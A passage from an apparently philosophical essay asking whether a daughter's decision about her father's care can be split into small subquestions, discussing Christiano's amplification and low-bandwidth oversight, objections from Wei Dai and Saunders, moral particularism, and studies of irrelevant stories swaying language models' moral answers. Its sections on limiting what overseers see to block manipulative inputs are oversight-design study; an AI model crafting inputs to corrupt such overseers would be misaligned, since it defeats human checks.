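This worry has some basis when the question is moral. Christiano gives the example of a person who reads a thought experiment about torture, panics and gives an irrational answer. A daughter who badly wanted permission could write pages so moving that any reader would grant it. But Nussbaum thinks people sometimes come to see what matters by being moved. A limit on length would restrict enlightening passages as well as manipulative ones.

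Christiano suggests a way to tell these apart. A persuasive argument is suspect if someone it persuaded would no longer think it should have persuaded them once they fully understood how it did so. A helper moved by the place at the table would probably pass this test, since "I changed my mind because this habit shows what the house means to him" still sounds like a good reason when stated without emotion. The small pieces are there in case an attack does harm before anyone can apply such a test.

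### Where the five bits come from

To claim that splitting a question makes it safer, Christiano needs a sense in which the parts are simpler than the whole. He imagines picking questions at random by some mixture of harmless methods, and writes µ(*Q*) for the probability that this produces the question *Q*. The complexity of *Q* is then

*k*(*Q*) = −log µ(*Q*),

so common questions are simple and rare ones are complex. One of the methods has a special role. Half the time, the process picks a random question and then picks one of the subquestions that come up in answering it.

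Now take a subquestion *Q*′. Many different parent questions *Q*₁, *Q*₂, … might lead to it, just as "When did this happen?" might come up in explaining almost any event. If each parent has *N* subquestions, the process reaches *Q*′ through a given parent with probability ½ × µ(*Q*ᵢ) × 1/*N*. Adding up all the parents gives

µ(*Q*′) ≥ Σµ(*Q*ᵢ) / 2*N*.

The subquestion is simpler than its actual parent *Q* if µ(*Q*′) is greater than µ(*Q*). The inequality guarantees this whenever

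µ(*Q*) / Σµ(*Q*ᵢ) < 1 / 2*N*.

The left-hand side is the probability that *Q* was the parent, as estimated by someone who sees only the subquestion and knows how common each possible parent is. A subquestion therefore counts as simpler if a reader can't easily guess where it came from. With 16 subquestions, the threshold is 1/32. Since 32 is 2⁵, a reader must still lack about 5 bits of information about the parent, equivalent to the answers to five yes-or-no questions with even odds. Four bits come from the 16 subquestions and one from the factor of a half.

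As a rough example, imagine 1,000 equally common questions about care homes that might all lead to a subquestion about what a father wants. Suppose each detail in the daughter's account fits one family in twenty, independently of the others. A subquestion that mentions one detail leaves 50 possible parent questions, so a guess is right one time in 50 and the subquestion passes. With two details, only two or three possibilities remain, and it fails. A helper may therefore know that a man said "do whatever is easiest for you", or that his daughter made a promise, but not both. On Nussbaum's view, though, the promise is part of what gives the remark its meaning.

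Christiano is certain that this definition of complexity isn't the right one, and he expects someone to find a better one. The 5 bits are also sufficient but not strictly necessary, since a question can be common for reasons other than being a frequent subquestion. Pointers soften the requirement too, because a detail that would identify the family can stay in the tree behind a numbered pointer that other helpers can open. The scheme deliberately gives up any single helper's view of how the details fit together.

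### How many words fit in a safe question

Five bits is the content of only about four to eight characters of written English, by Claude Shannon's estimate. Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the successive characters of a text and concluded that written English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. Mahoney, who cites this estimate in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, ran simulations that suggest 1.1 or less. If each split had to lose only five bits, the daughter's account could go through many splits with little damage.

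The limit on the total size of what a helper sees is far stricter. Christiano asks how many random questions people would have to draw before finding one that contained an attack on a careful, well-briefed person. One worker who produces a question every 30 seconds makes about 200,000 a year, and ten workers make two million. Workers who deliberately looked for attacks would find them perhaps ten to a thousand times more often than by drawing at random. Christiano therefore thinks people could feasibly check the equivalent of 100 million (10⁸) random questions, and he would be surprised if that search found an attack. He feels "pretty safe" at 10⁸ and "pretty unsafe" at 10³⁰, and he doesn't know where in between the attacks would begin.

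William Saunders, an AI safety researcher, treated the two numbers as the number of different messages a helper may ever see, and worked out how long those messages could be. He estimated that 10⁸ corresponds to about 10 words of typical English and 10³⁰ to about 38. If the words can be any sequence from a 10,000-word vocabulary, the lengths are two and seven words. The estimate for typical English looks high. An average word with its space is about five and a half characters, so at Shannon's rates 10⁸ allows only four to eight words, and 10³⁰ allows 14 to 30.

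The competent root question about the father is 40 words long, even though it already leaves out the brother and the place at the table. That is too long even for the set that Christiano considers unsafe. The father's six-word remark fits within the safe limit, but adding the nine words "She promised her mother to keep him at home" exceeds it. So under the safe limit, no helper could read the remark and the promise together, though someone could read each separately and pass up a short report.

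Saunders argues that if a helper can only ever receive one of 100 million messages, someone could in principle record a person's response to each and replace the person with the resulting table. Anyone who doubts that a tree of such tables could do a task should also doubt that a tree of helpers under the same limit could do it. Nussbaum would not welcome this description of moral judgment, since she thinks a doctor who could only look up symptoms would be a poor one. The defence is that the intelligence would come from combining a huge number of lookups, not from any one of them.

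Saunders also describes a much looser version, which he calls high-bandwidth oversight, where a helper has between 15 minutes and a day and may read as much as they can in that time. He calls the stricter version low-bandwidth oversight, and warns against crediting either version with the other's advantages. High-bandwidth helpers bring common sense to a problem, but a single corrupted helper could spread the corruption through the tree. Christiano thinks low-bandwidth oversight is more likely to stay secure as systems become more powerful. Saunders became more nervous about the whole approach once he understood this, although he thinks high-bandwidth oversight might serve as a stopgap for limited tasks.

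The same warning applies to the reply to Nussbaum. The claim that details can be fetched is strong for a high-bandwidth helper, who could spend an hour on the daughter's pages and follow up anything odd. It is weaker for a low-bandwidth helper, who can fetch any detail but only a few words at a time.

### Dai's objection from translation

Wei Dai, a programmer who has written about AI safety for many years, argues that some knowledge can be applied only to whole inputs. In translation, for example, a person fluent in two languages has learned from an enormous number of sentences and couldn't write down most of what they learned. They use this knowledge when they read a sentence and a translation comes to mind. If ten people each see one word, most of that knowledge goes unused, even though together they have read the whole sentence.

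Christiano agrees that this would happen, but proposes to go on splitting tasks anyway. He expects translation quality to fall. After enough rounds, the system may have no knowledge of French and be able to suggest only that someone consult a dictionary. The original person has been replaced by what he calls an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to perhaps the billion most common queries.

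Dai's main concern is that understanding people works like translation. When he tries to be helpful, he notices that he builds a picture of the other person from everything he knows about them and about people in general. He uses it to interpret their request, then looks for a response that balances the request as worded against the person's values and their control over the outcome. He can't see how he does most of this, so he couldn't write it out as steps for separate helpers. He expects a system that can't do this to be too literal and often to miss that a sentence is ambiguous, as people with a shallow grasp of a language tend to do.

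This last point weakens the case for fetching details more than anything about translation does. The helper on the first route went looking because "do whatever is easiest for you" sounded like politeness. A literal-minded helper would read it as permission and have no reason to open anything else. Pointers only work if someone can tell when a short text is not enough, and on Dai's account that ability is among those lost when the pieces get small.

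Christiano doubts that the loss is so complete. In discussion with Dai, he sketched how a tree might translate a sentence by first describing its meaning. Helpers would ask whether a phrase was an idiom, what its parts could mean, and which combinations were plausible. Dai offered a test sentence about some of the undisciplined children in a teacher's class, who "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time". Christiano's procedure tries each way of cutting the sentence in two, lists likely meanings for both halves, and checks which pairs fit together. He admitted that the procedure would have to go a lot deeper to find the second reading he thought Dai had in mind, which was about what the undisciplined children tended to do. Finding it might require searching a very large database of usage.

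A fluent reader can do this without a database, though they may well notice only one of the readings. Dai asked what would happen if the helpers lacked a concept that linguists use or have yet to discover. He mentioned implicature, in which speakers convey more than their words literally mean, as the father does in his remark. People understood such remarks long before anyone had a theory of them, but a tree that works from explicit steps would need something like the theory.

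Christiano has better evidence from pictures. He played three rounds of a game in which two debaters try to convince a judge about what an image shows, and the judge can't see it. One debater might claim that it shows a cat because the ears are pointed, and that the ears are pointed because two lines meet at about 60 degrees. If the debaters still disagree at the end, the judge may look at a single pixel. Christiano believes that the honest debater can win quite easily. Few perceptions are more immediate than recognising a cat, so if small claims can support that, perhaps they can also support the perception that a father is hiding what he wants. Audi's comparison with seeing that a friend is upset suggests the same.

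But the debaters had seen the whole picture, so they knew they were defending a cat before they chose which lines to mention. In an amplification tree, helpers have to work from pixels to cat without knowing the answer at the start. Christiano thinks they could follow the same tree of claims in reverse. That may work for a cat, whose outline people can describe in advance, but it is less clear for the daughter's father, because someone would have to suspect what he is hiding before they knew which signs to collect.

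### Learning about values from outside

Christiano also argues that the helpers don't need to have the missing knowledge themselves. A system that can't translate could learn to use outside sources well, including human experts, and store what it learned in a form that helpers can consult. He accepts that outside sources bring their own dangers, which the system would have to weigh against the benefits. But he sees an advantage in separating the problem of trusting these sources from the problem of training the system.

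For moral questions, the stored information would include people's values. Christiano imagines these as large trees of messages, with entries such as "In situations with character {x} the user mostly cares about {y}", followed by the conditions under which that would change. Each pair of braces stands for a subtree that could be enormous. An entry for the father might record that he mostly cares about not being a burden when his daughter raises the subject, but that this might change if his son were living in the house, and it could list any number of further conditions.

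This is a serious reply to Nussbaum, because the trees could be as detailed as the universal rules she distinguishes from general ones. They could even record how the force of one consideration depends on others. But someone still has to fill them in. A person who has read about the son's offer and taken it seriously can easily write the condition about him, but the family laughed at the offer and might not have thought to include it.

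Dai answers that learning from outside experts only shifts the problem to them. If the system shows an expert large chunks of a situation, it may expose them to an attack and then learn from a corrupted expert. If it shows them only small chunks, they can't use their full knowledge, and the system learns less than they know. He also questions what the helpers would still contribute, because if they do little more than follow literal instructions, an ordinary machine learning system might as well learn from the same sources directly.

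On values, Christiano responds that people get by with informal ideas of what others want and improve them over time, and he expects the system to do the same. Dai replies that people start with a lot of knowledge about one another, some inherited and some learned over a lifetime, and that they revise it by processes nobody can yet describe. The system's improvised version may work much less well, and Christiano doesn't claim otherwise. He aims for a system that tries to do what people want and can discuss its own limitations sensibly with them. Such a system could still make moral mistakes that a wiser person would avoid.

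Christiano gives an example of how splitting a question about values into innocent-looking parts can go wrong, and it closely resembles the daughter's tree. One helper is asked "What does the user want?" and returns a description. Another is then asked "What behavior is best according to those values?" The second helper treats the description as settled and has no reason to check it. Christiano would have the second question ask what to do given a best guess about the user's values, so that finding out more becomes a possible answer. The root node in the daughter's tree received "He has no firm preference" as a fact. If it had received this as a best guess, it might have suggested that the daughter talk to him again.

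Dai misread this example when he first saw it. He assumed that any description of someone's values would include the uncertainty about them, because leaving that out seemed too obvious a mistake, so he thought the example was about something else. The point of a short paragraph was lost between two specialists, and Dai understood it only because he could ask what it meant. The episode supports Christiano's belief in asking back, but it also supports Dai's warning, since a reader who misunderstands a text may find it perfectly clear.

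Christiano later added a note to his proposal conceding that meta-execution can't work on its own, though he still thought the basic approach to security was plausible.

### Unsent details and unusable details

The exchange between Dai and Christiano separates two kinds of loss that look the same from outside. A detail is *unsent* if it never reaches a helper who could have used it. It is *unusable* if helpers can access it, and may have read it, but it would change the answer only for someone who considered it together with the other details.

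No text in the one-way tree mentioned the brother or his offer. A pointer to the daughter's pages would fix that if somebody followed it. The father's remark did reach a helper, but without the promise or the place at the table. Pointers can supply those too, as long as one person is allowed to read all three, which the strict limit forbids. Under that limit, one helper reports that the remark may be polite, another that the promise was sincere, and a third that the habit suggests attachment to the house. A fourth has to draw a conclusion from these reports. If moral perception is a fast inference, as Hole recommends Nussbaum accept, the fourth helper might reach the same conclusion by slow inference. If it is more like fluent translation, the remark may be unusable in this form, however accurate the reports are.

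Researchers could test whether a loss comes from the summary or from splitting up the account by comparing three groups of judges. In the first group, each judge would read a summary. In the second, many people would each read a small piece of the full account. In the third, each judge would read the full account alone. If the second group did as well as the third and better than the first, the summary had left something out. If the third group did better than the first but the second did not, even after opening every piece, the loss came from the splitting.

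The two losses also have different remedies. Better labels, larger budgets and a chance to question the daughter help with unsent details. The main remedy for unusable details is to show a single reader more of the account, which also exposes that reader to anything in it that might mislead them.

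## The case for leaving particulars out

Examiners mark papers without seeing the names, and courts keep some true facts from juries. Both practices assume that people can judge better when they know less. If the same holds for moral questions, whoever worded the daughter's root question may have improved it by leaving out the brother's offer and the place at the table. Some philosophers argue that moral reasoning needs sparse descriptions, and some psychologists have evidence that detailed ones mislead people.

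### Omitting true facts and adding false ones

In her 1988 address *Constructivisms in Ethics*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2015) argues that many critics who call moral theories too abstract are really objecting to idealization. To abstract is to leave some true predicates out of a description and let nothing in the argument depend on them. To idealize is to add false predicates. If a man is old and ill, calling him "an old man" abstracts from his illness, while calling him "an old man in perfect health" idealizes him. Reasoning that only abstracts still applies to him, but reasoning that idealizes applies only to people who match the ideal.

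O'Neill points out that all reasoning involves abstraction, since even the most detailed description leaves something indeterminate. She therefore doesn't object to abstraction in general, but thinks it can hide an idealization. Her example is the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles of justice people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position or desires. Rawls shaped the veil to hide how far people's desires depend on one another, then treated the choosers as independent individuals who all want the same few goods. O'Neill objects that no human being is independent in that way. This idealization is hard to notice because the veil seems only to remove information.

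The daughter's tree contains a similar slip. "A widowed man with early dementia lives alone" abstracts from many details but is true. "He has no firm preference and leaves the choice to her" implies that the father's wishes are separate from his daughter's and that his words simply report those wishes. This idealizes him if what he wants depends partly on what he thinks she can bear.

Leaving out the brother is an abstraction, at least in the text itself. Favara explains in *Abstraction and Idealization* that describing people by some of their properties does not deny that they have others. But a helper who assumes that a text is complete will read the omission as a denial and take the two options in the root question to be the only ones. The reader of a one-way summary can therefore end up with an idealized case even if every word is true. A sentence warning that the list of options is incomplete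 would help, and it wouldn't require anyone to foresee the brother.

Favara's main complaint is that O'Neill's distinction gives too little guidance. It rules out false predicates but doesn't help people choose among the countless true descriptions of the father. Borrowing from the economist Amartya Sen, Favara separates a description of a thing from a good description to give, which depends on its purpose. She adds that Nussbaum agrees with O'Neill about idealization but finds O'Neill's abstractions too thin. O'Neill starts from agents who are minimally rational and might come into conflict, whereas Nussbaum wants to start from a fuller account of what a human life needs.

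O'Neill offers some guidance, because applying her principles directs attention to particular facts. She rejects coercion and deception in very general terms, but says that whether an arrangement is just depends on whether the people affected could have refused or renegotiated it. A vulnerable person's apparent consent doesn't settle the matter. Because the father depends on his daughter, a helper applying this test would ask what would have happened if he had said no. The brother's offer to move in then becomes relevant, since with that alternative the father could more easily refuse. An abstract principle can therefore give a helper a reason to look for a particular fact, provided the helper can ask.

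### How much detail a universal principle can hold

An earlier source for Nussbaum's distinction between general and universal rules is the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* calls his clarity on this point his most important undisputed contribution. Hare contrasts universal principles with singular ones, which refer to an individual, and general principles with specific ones. "Always give true evidence on oath" is much more specific than "Always tell the truth", but just as universal.

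The daughter's particulars can go into a universal principle too. It would concern any widower with early dementia who still lays a place for his wife, whose daughter promised his wife to keep him at home, whose son once offered to move in, and who now tells the daughter to do whatever is easiest for her. The principle fits hardly any family, but it is still universal because it names nobody. So most of what Nussbaum calls particular is specific detail that could also apply to someone else.

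Hare holds that names themselves make no moral difference. He imagines that A owes money to B, who owes money to C, and that the law lets creditors imprison their debtors. B may decide to have A imprisoned. But if B says he *ought* to, he commits himself to a principle under which C ought to imprison him, which he probably won't accept. Similarly, the daughter could ask whether her own children should one day take her at her word if she told them to do whatever was easiest. Taking the names out of a case makes this check easier, which is an advantage of sending the question to strangers.

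Hare's theory gives less support to leaving out anything else. In an early essay, he observed that accepting a very general command, such as never to lie, is harder than deciding about one particular lie, because the command covers countless situations whose details nobody knows yet. A helper who answers a 40-word question about fathers and care homes faces the same difficulty. In his later work, Hare required people making moral judgments to weigh the preferences of everyone affected as if those preferences were their own, which nobody can do for the father without finding out what he prefers.

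The distinction also narrows Nussbaum's third reason for putting particulars first, that nobody can replace a person we love. "People should take special care of their own parents" is a universal principle, yet it directs each of us to one or two irreplaceable people. A helper who has never met the father can apply this principle, although it leaves out the attachment itself.

R. M. Hare's son John, also a philosopher, thinks universal principles have a limit. According to Moral Apologetics' *Chapter 6, John Hare's Moral Gap*, a summary of part of his book, he considers five objections to universalism and rejects four as applied to his own version. He accepts the fifth, and so agrees that some moral judgments cannot be made universal, but he denies that this makes morality less demanding. Even if he is right, the daughter can tell a helper in a few words that she loves her father, and a longer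 account would not make the helper love him.

### Aristotle's general knowledge

Vaccarezza (2018), in *An Eye on Particulars with the End in Sight*, challenges the reading of Aristotle that Nussbaum relies on. Vaccarezza grants that Aristotle thought ethics too irregular for a complete set of rules, but argues that practical wisdom in his sense also requires knowledge of general ends.

The argument uses Aristotle's model of practical reasoning, the practical syllogism. One premise states a general end, such as that children should not exploit a parent's politeness. The other identifies the present situation as a case of that kind, for example that this father is only being polite. Perception supplies the second premise. McDowell, who goes further than Nussbaum, holds that nobody can write the first one down in a definite form. Vaccarezza replies that Aristotle's text gives general knowledge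 several roles:

- He says that some acts, such as theft and murder, are bad in themselves, so no circumstances make them right.
- He says that a person looking for the right balance between excess and deficiency has a target in view.
- He says that practical wisdom is not concerned *only* with universals, which implies that it is partly concerned with them.

Robert Louden (1991), in *Aristotle's Practical Particularism*, similarly notes that Aristotle credits the wise with an organising knowledge of the good life that people with mere experience lack. Scholars still disagree about whether Aristotle was a particularist, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and Vaccarezza herself observes that for centuries readers took him for a straightforward believer in universal rules. His authority therefore can't decide the matter, but the syllogism does show that a subquestion can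 state the general end in full, and that the loss comes when somebody has to recognise what kind of case this is.

Vaccarezza also reports that Nussbaum, in a 1999 article on virtue ethics, conceded that rules are often valuable because people may lack the time, information or moral development to assess a situation well, or may be biased. A helper with fifteen minutes and 40 words lacks both time and information, so by Nussbaum's standard that helper should rely on rules more than the daughter's friend would. Nussbaum could reply that the tree created the lack of information by cutting the account.

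Applying the lessons of one case to another also requires general knowledge. In *The Power of Example*, O'Neill (1986) criticises philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein who hoped to do ethics by examining examples, mostly from novels, and seeing what they wanted to say about them. No real situation matches a rich example in every respect, so someone has to decide which similarities matter, and O'Neill doesn't see how they could do this without principles. Adding detail makes this harder because it gives the example more features that might not match.

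Novels also hide how much people disagree about what happened. O'Neill remarks that no reader can sensibly suggest that Raskolnikov, the murderer in Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*, was mistaken and that somebody else finished off his victim. Dostoevsky has settled the facts, but nobody has done so for the daughter, whose brother might describe his offer quite differently. Readers of a novel also don't have to act. O'Neill gives the example of coming to see a burdened, compliant family member as something close to a slave. The new description is startling, but it leaves open what anyone should do.

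### Evidence that detail misleads

In the best-known experiment on this subject, described in *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic paid people five dollars to fill in a survey, then invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. Some people read figures about hunger in Africa. Others read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and saw her photograph. In one version, readers of Rokia's story gave $2.38 on average, readers of the figures gave $1.14, and people who received both gave $1.43.

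The smaller gift was not obviously the wiser one, even though a girl's name and face are little help in judging how much good a dollar will do, and so seem to distort judgment. People whom Small and colleagues taught about the effect beforehand gave less to Rokia and no more to the people described by statistics. Having less detail may only have made donors less generous.

The effect itself is also in doubt. Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman (2023) repeated two of the experiments with about 1,000 people and found no sign of it. Their participants made only hypothetical donations, so the comparison is imperfect. But their sample was several times larger than the original ones, and their reanalysis of earlier research suggested that journals had published too many positive results. So Rokia's story is now weak evidence that particulars distort moral judgment.

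The evidence is stronger for language models, at least small ones. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short, unrelated stories before moral questions. They took 30 stories from a psychological database, ten pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant, and rewrote them in the second person. In one unpleasant story, a smelly drunk man grabs "you" by the sleeve at a railway station. After the story, the word "Later" introduced a moral question with two possible actions. The right choice was clear in 687 of these scenarios, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. The table gives each model's average probability of choosing the action that followed a common moral rule in the clear scenarios.

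| Model | No story | Pleasant story | Neutral story | Unpleasant story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

Llama's probability of choosing the right action fell by about 30 points after an unpleasant story and by about 20 after a neutral one, so most of the drop came from adding irrelevant text of any kind. Neutral text had little effect on Qwen, but an unpleasant story lowered its probability by 12 points. GPT-4.1, by far the strongest of the four, moved by only about one point, but its probability of choosing the wrong action still rose sevenfold, from 0.18% to 1.25%.

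Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context cut Qwen's loss to about two points but slightly increased the losses of Gemma and Llama. On a set of 50 scenarios, letting Qwen reason before answering cut its loss after unpleasant stories from about seven points to about one. Its reasoning still sometimes linked the story to the question, for instance with the assumption that an earlier annoyance had left the user in a bad mood.

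Stories still changed the weaker models' judgments when the cases were longer. Shaw and colleagues also used 250 posts, averaging over 2,000 characters, from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. Qwen's average probability of blaming the writer was 49% with no story, 22% after a neutral one and 12% after an unpleasant one. GPT-4.1's stayed between 5% and 6%. All four models are well behind the best of late 2026, and a July 2026 test of moral sensitivity had a more favourable result, so these figures are a poor guide to how a current model would treat the daughter's pages.

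Shaw and colleagues suggest separating fact-gathering from the decision and cutting prompts down to the core facts of the case. An amplification tree does both. But whoever cuts the prompt has to read the full text first, and if irrelevant stories can sway a model's judgment, they might also sway its choice of what to cut. The experiment also tested only stories from outside the case, not whether details of the case itself make judgments worse.

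A filter might not be able to tell the two apart. One of the pleasant stories describes somebody making coffee, slicing cucumber and sitting down at the kitchen table with a newspaper. A model that had learned to discard such mild domestic scenes would very likely also discard the place the father lays for his wife.

### Where outcomes settle the question

Psychologists have compared expert judgment with simple formulas for decades, and the formulas usually do at least as well. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, while experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. Experts compared especially badly when the evidence included interviews, where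 they might have hoped to gain most from detail.

Hiring shows the same pattern. Nathan Kuncel and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, compared two ways of combining test scores and other evidence about applicants. Ratings from a formula had a correlation of 0.44 with later job performance, compared with 0.28 when experts weighed the evidence in their heads. A formula gives the same weight to the same evidence every time, while an expert may be swayed by one striking feature of an applicant.

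Researchers in these studies could tell which method did better because they later learned whether the patient recovered or the employee did well. Parts of the daughter's question can be tested in the same way. Researchers can count falls, missed medicines and months of distress, so a formula might well predict the risks of each arrangement better than a friend who has read every page. But no later event will show whether her promise still binds her. Researchers could compare a formula's answer with a panel's verdict, but they would have to assume the panel was right, even though its members had used the kind of judgment being tested.

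The results also support short accounts less than they may seem to. They show that formulas combine evidence better than people do, not that people judge better with less evidence. The root node in the daughter's tree weighs three short answers informally, as the experts in these studies did, but with less information. Somebody also has to choose what goes into a formula. The psychologist Robyn Dawes, a strong advocate of formulas, argued in 1979 that people are good at picking out the relevant factors and worse at combining them, and Nussbaum's case is mostly about picking them out.

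### Choosing what a judge should not know

Particularists can accept that judges sometimes do better with less information and still ask who decides what to withhold. An examiner can mark papers without names because somebody has already judged that a name has no bearing on the quality of an answer. Shaw and colleagues had to make the same kind of judgment when they removed stories about events such as a death in the family, which might excuse someone from their usual duties. They acknowledge that what counts as irrelevant depends on context. They could sort the stories only because they had read them and knew what questions would follow.

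O'Neill concedes much of this. In *The Power of Example*, she writes that any situation fits many true descriptions, and that choosing one may be the most important part of moral deliberation. No algorithm can make this choice, but she thinks, following Kant, that people can make it more or less well, for example by listening to how others describe the situation and trying to think from everyone's standpoint. This is difficult in the daughter's tree because the helpers see only descriptions derived from her account and can't hear from her father or brother.

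Nussbaum wants judges to leave some considerations out. In *Poetic Justice* (1995), she recommends that judges and jurors imitate Adam Smith's ideal spectator, who cares about the people in a case but has no personal stake in it, and so sets aside personal safety and advantage. Nussbaum thinks reading novels is good practice for this, because readers become involved with characters whose fortunes cannot affect their own. She also expects judges to keep within the law and the limits of their office.

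A stranger who answers one subquestion has no stake in the daughter's family, so they already meet this condition. But the spectator must also vividly imagine what the situation is like for each person in it, which requires detail. Both requirements apply to some facts. If the daughter is exhausted, she should not favour the care home merely because the exhaustion is hers. But her exhaustion should count as much as anyone else's would, so a helper must know about it to weigh it.

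## Whether anyone can tell in advance which details will matter

Anyone who withholds a detail from a judge has to decide beforehand that it doesn't matter. In the daughter's tree, people make this decision about every detail in her pages when they word the root question, split it, or choose which pointers to open. A list of the details that matter in such cases would make these decisions much easier. The best-known argument against anything like such a list is in McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979), though it concerns rules for action rather than lists of details.

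### Why McDowell thinks no rulebook is complete

McDowell uses kindness as an example. A kind person reliably acts kindly when the situation calls for it, and does so because the situation calls for it, so they must be able to tell when it does. McDowell calls this ability a sensitivity and compares it to perception. The person needn't think of the act as kind, only as "the thing to do".

McDowell thinks no reasonably adult moral outlook can be written down as a set of principles from which, together with the facts of a case, each judgment could be deduced. However subtle the rules, "cases would inevitably turn up" in which applying them mechanically would seem wrong to the person who wrote them. That person need not have changed their mind, because the rules never fully captured what they thought.

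McDowell expects an unprejudiced reader to recognise this, and he doesn't try to prove it. He spends more effort answering the objection that people who follow no statable principle can't be consistent, because consistency means going on in the same way. He uses Wittgenstein's example of a man who has been adding 2, reaches 1000, and continues with 1004 and 1008, convinced that he is doing what he did before. Everything the man said and wrote up to 1000 fits both his rule and ours. So even in arithmetic, a rule in words doesn't guarantee that people will apply it alike. We rely on a shared sense of what counts as similar, and McDowell sees no reason to demand a firmer basis for moral judgment.

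He adds that any attempt to write down how one should live will consist of rough generalisations and examples followed by "and so on", which works only if the hearer understands how to continue. A checklist for the person wording the root question, such as "Include his health, his wishes, money, any promises, and so on", would have the same weakness. Someone who could tell from "and so on" to include the brother's offer probably wouldn't need the checklist.

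McDowell also gives a reason to worry about splitting a question by type of consideration. Sometimes what matters most is that one person has a right to something, even though respecting it will upset someone else. A person who noticed only feelings would act wrongly in such a case, so real kindness requires knowing when fairness matters more. McDowell concludes that the virtues are a single sensitivity, not a collection of separate ones. In the daughter's tree, one helper considered what the father wants and another considered what the daughter owes. If McDowell is right, neither helper could do even their own part well.

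He also argues that some considerations are silenced rather than outweighed. For a courageous person, danger may be no reason at all to run away in one situation, though it would be a reason in another. The helper who considered the promise answered that it "counts for something". If the father has released his daughter from the promise, it may count for nothing, and the root node would be weighing a reason that no longer exists.

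### A list of details is easier than a set of rules

None of this shows that a checklist is impossible. Paul Churchland notes in *Rules* that chess masters can't state rules that would make another person a master. But anyone can record a chess position in one line of text, because the rules of the game determine in advance which facts can matter: where the pieces stand, whose turn it is, and a little about earlier moves. McDowell's argument is about getting from the facts to a verdict. To rule out a checklist, he would also need to show that the facts that can matter are open-ended.

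*Particular Reasons* (Berker) describes particularists as holding that it takes judgment to see which features of a situation are relevant, and judgment again to see what they add up to. Particularists usually believe both, but people can accept one without the other. *Particularism and Moral Theory* (Cullity and Holton 2002) separates two sorts of principle. One states conditions under which a certain verdict is always correct, and the other states conditions that always count in favour of a verdict but can be outweighed. A philosopher who rejects all principles of the first sort can still accept some of the second, and the paper gives Nussbaum as an example of this weaker particularism. On such a view, a checklist could safely include the features that always count, such as the father's distress, but it would still be incomplete.

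A checklist can also be too long to use. *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, a paper on the general principles used in medical ethics, takes the claim at issue to be that nobody can "finitely or reasonably" list the exceptions. A checklist with ten thousand headings would be finite, but a helper with fifteen minutes couldn't use it. Churchland similarly argues that no living creature could search a huge stock of rules for the relevant ones in time to act. A computer might be able to, so this objection is weaker for a tree of AI helpers than for a tree of people.

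### Dancy's holism and the shape of a situation

Jonathan Dancy gives a more general reason to expect trouble with lists. He defends the holism of reasons, the view that whether and how a feature counts depends on the other features present. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, "Moral Particularism," begins with a nonmoral example. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe the thing is blue, and no longer even a weak or outweighed reason to believe it is red.

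Dancy thinks moral reasons behave in the same way. It is usually considerate to wipe a person's brow, but this gives us no reason to wipe the brow of someone who is sweating from the effort of torturing somebody. A generalist can try to build the exceptions into the rule, so that a promise is a reason to act unless the promised act is immoral, or somebody extracted the promise by force, and so on. Dancy objects that these additions play a different role from the promise. The absence of force is what he calls an enabling condition, which allows the promise to be a reason but is not itself a reason to keep one's word. This is a problem for anyone who drafts a subquestion by listing the reasons on each side, since an honest list could omit every fact that determines whether the items on it are reasons at all.

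Dancy also rejects the obvious way to test whether a feature is relevant, which is to ask what it would show if nothing else mattered. He compares this to measuring a footballer's contribution to a win by asking how the match would have gone with no other players on the field. The helper who read only "do whatever is easiest for you" was in effect applying this test to the father's remark.

In *Moral Reasons* (1993), Dancy writes that a situation has a shape. Nica (2013), in *Narrative and Justification in Moral Particularism*, explains this with Dancy's comparison to a building. A description of a building starts in the right place and brings some features forward while others stay in the background. The listener can learn from its order how the features are related. Listing the details from left to right would produce an inventory without describing how you see the building. For Dancy,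 justifying a moral choice mostly means describing the situation this way, so that other people see it as you do.

A short text can preserve the shape of a situation. "He told her to do whatever was easiest, as he lays the table for his dead wife" is under twenty words long, and it gives a reader reason to think he may mind. A longer list that puts the remark under "wishes" and the table under "symptoms" might not. But a writer must already see the connection to write the sentence. Nica also worries that an ethics based on persuasive stories might reward whoever tells the most appealing one, and imagines someone replacing the argument over abortion with a touching advertisement. He answers that Dancy judges an account by whether it is coherent, not by how strongly it moves people. But a one-sided story can also be coherent, so this standard helps only if the reader can check the account against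 other facts.

Experience is still useful under holism. Hole objects that a child who hears "stealing is wrong" needs a principle to apply next time. Dancy replies that the parent is reminding the child how much it can matter that something belongs to somebody else. He thinks people learn from earlier cases a range of differences that a feature can make. He compares this to knowing the word "and", which is used differently in "two and two make four" and "And what do you think you are doing?" Somebody who has seen a parent hide a wish out of politeness can't conclude that this father is hiding one, but they know it is worth checking.

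A particularist can therefore accept a checklist of places to look, but would reject using one to decide when to stop looking. A list of places to look is useful to someone who has the full account or can ask about it. A helper who has only a summary and can't ask questions learns from the list only how much they don't know.

### Patterns that nobody has written down

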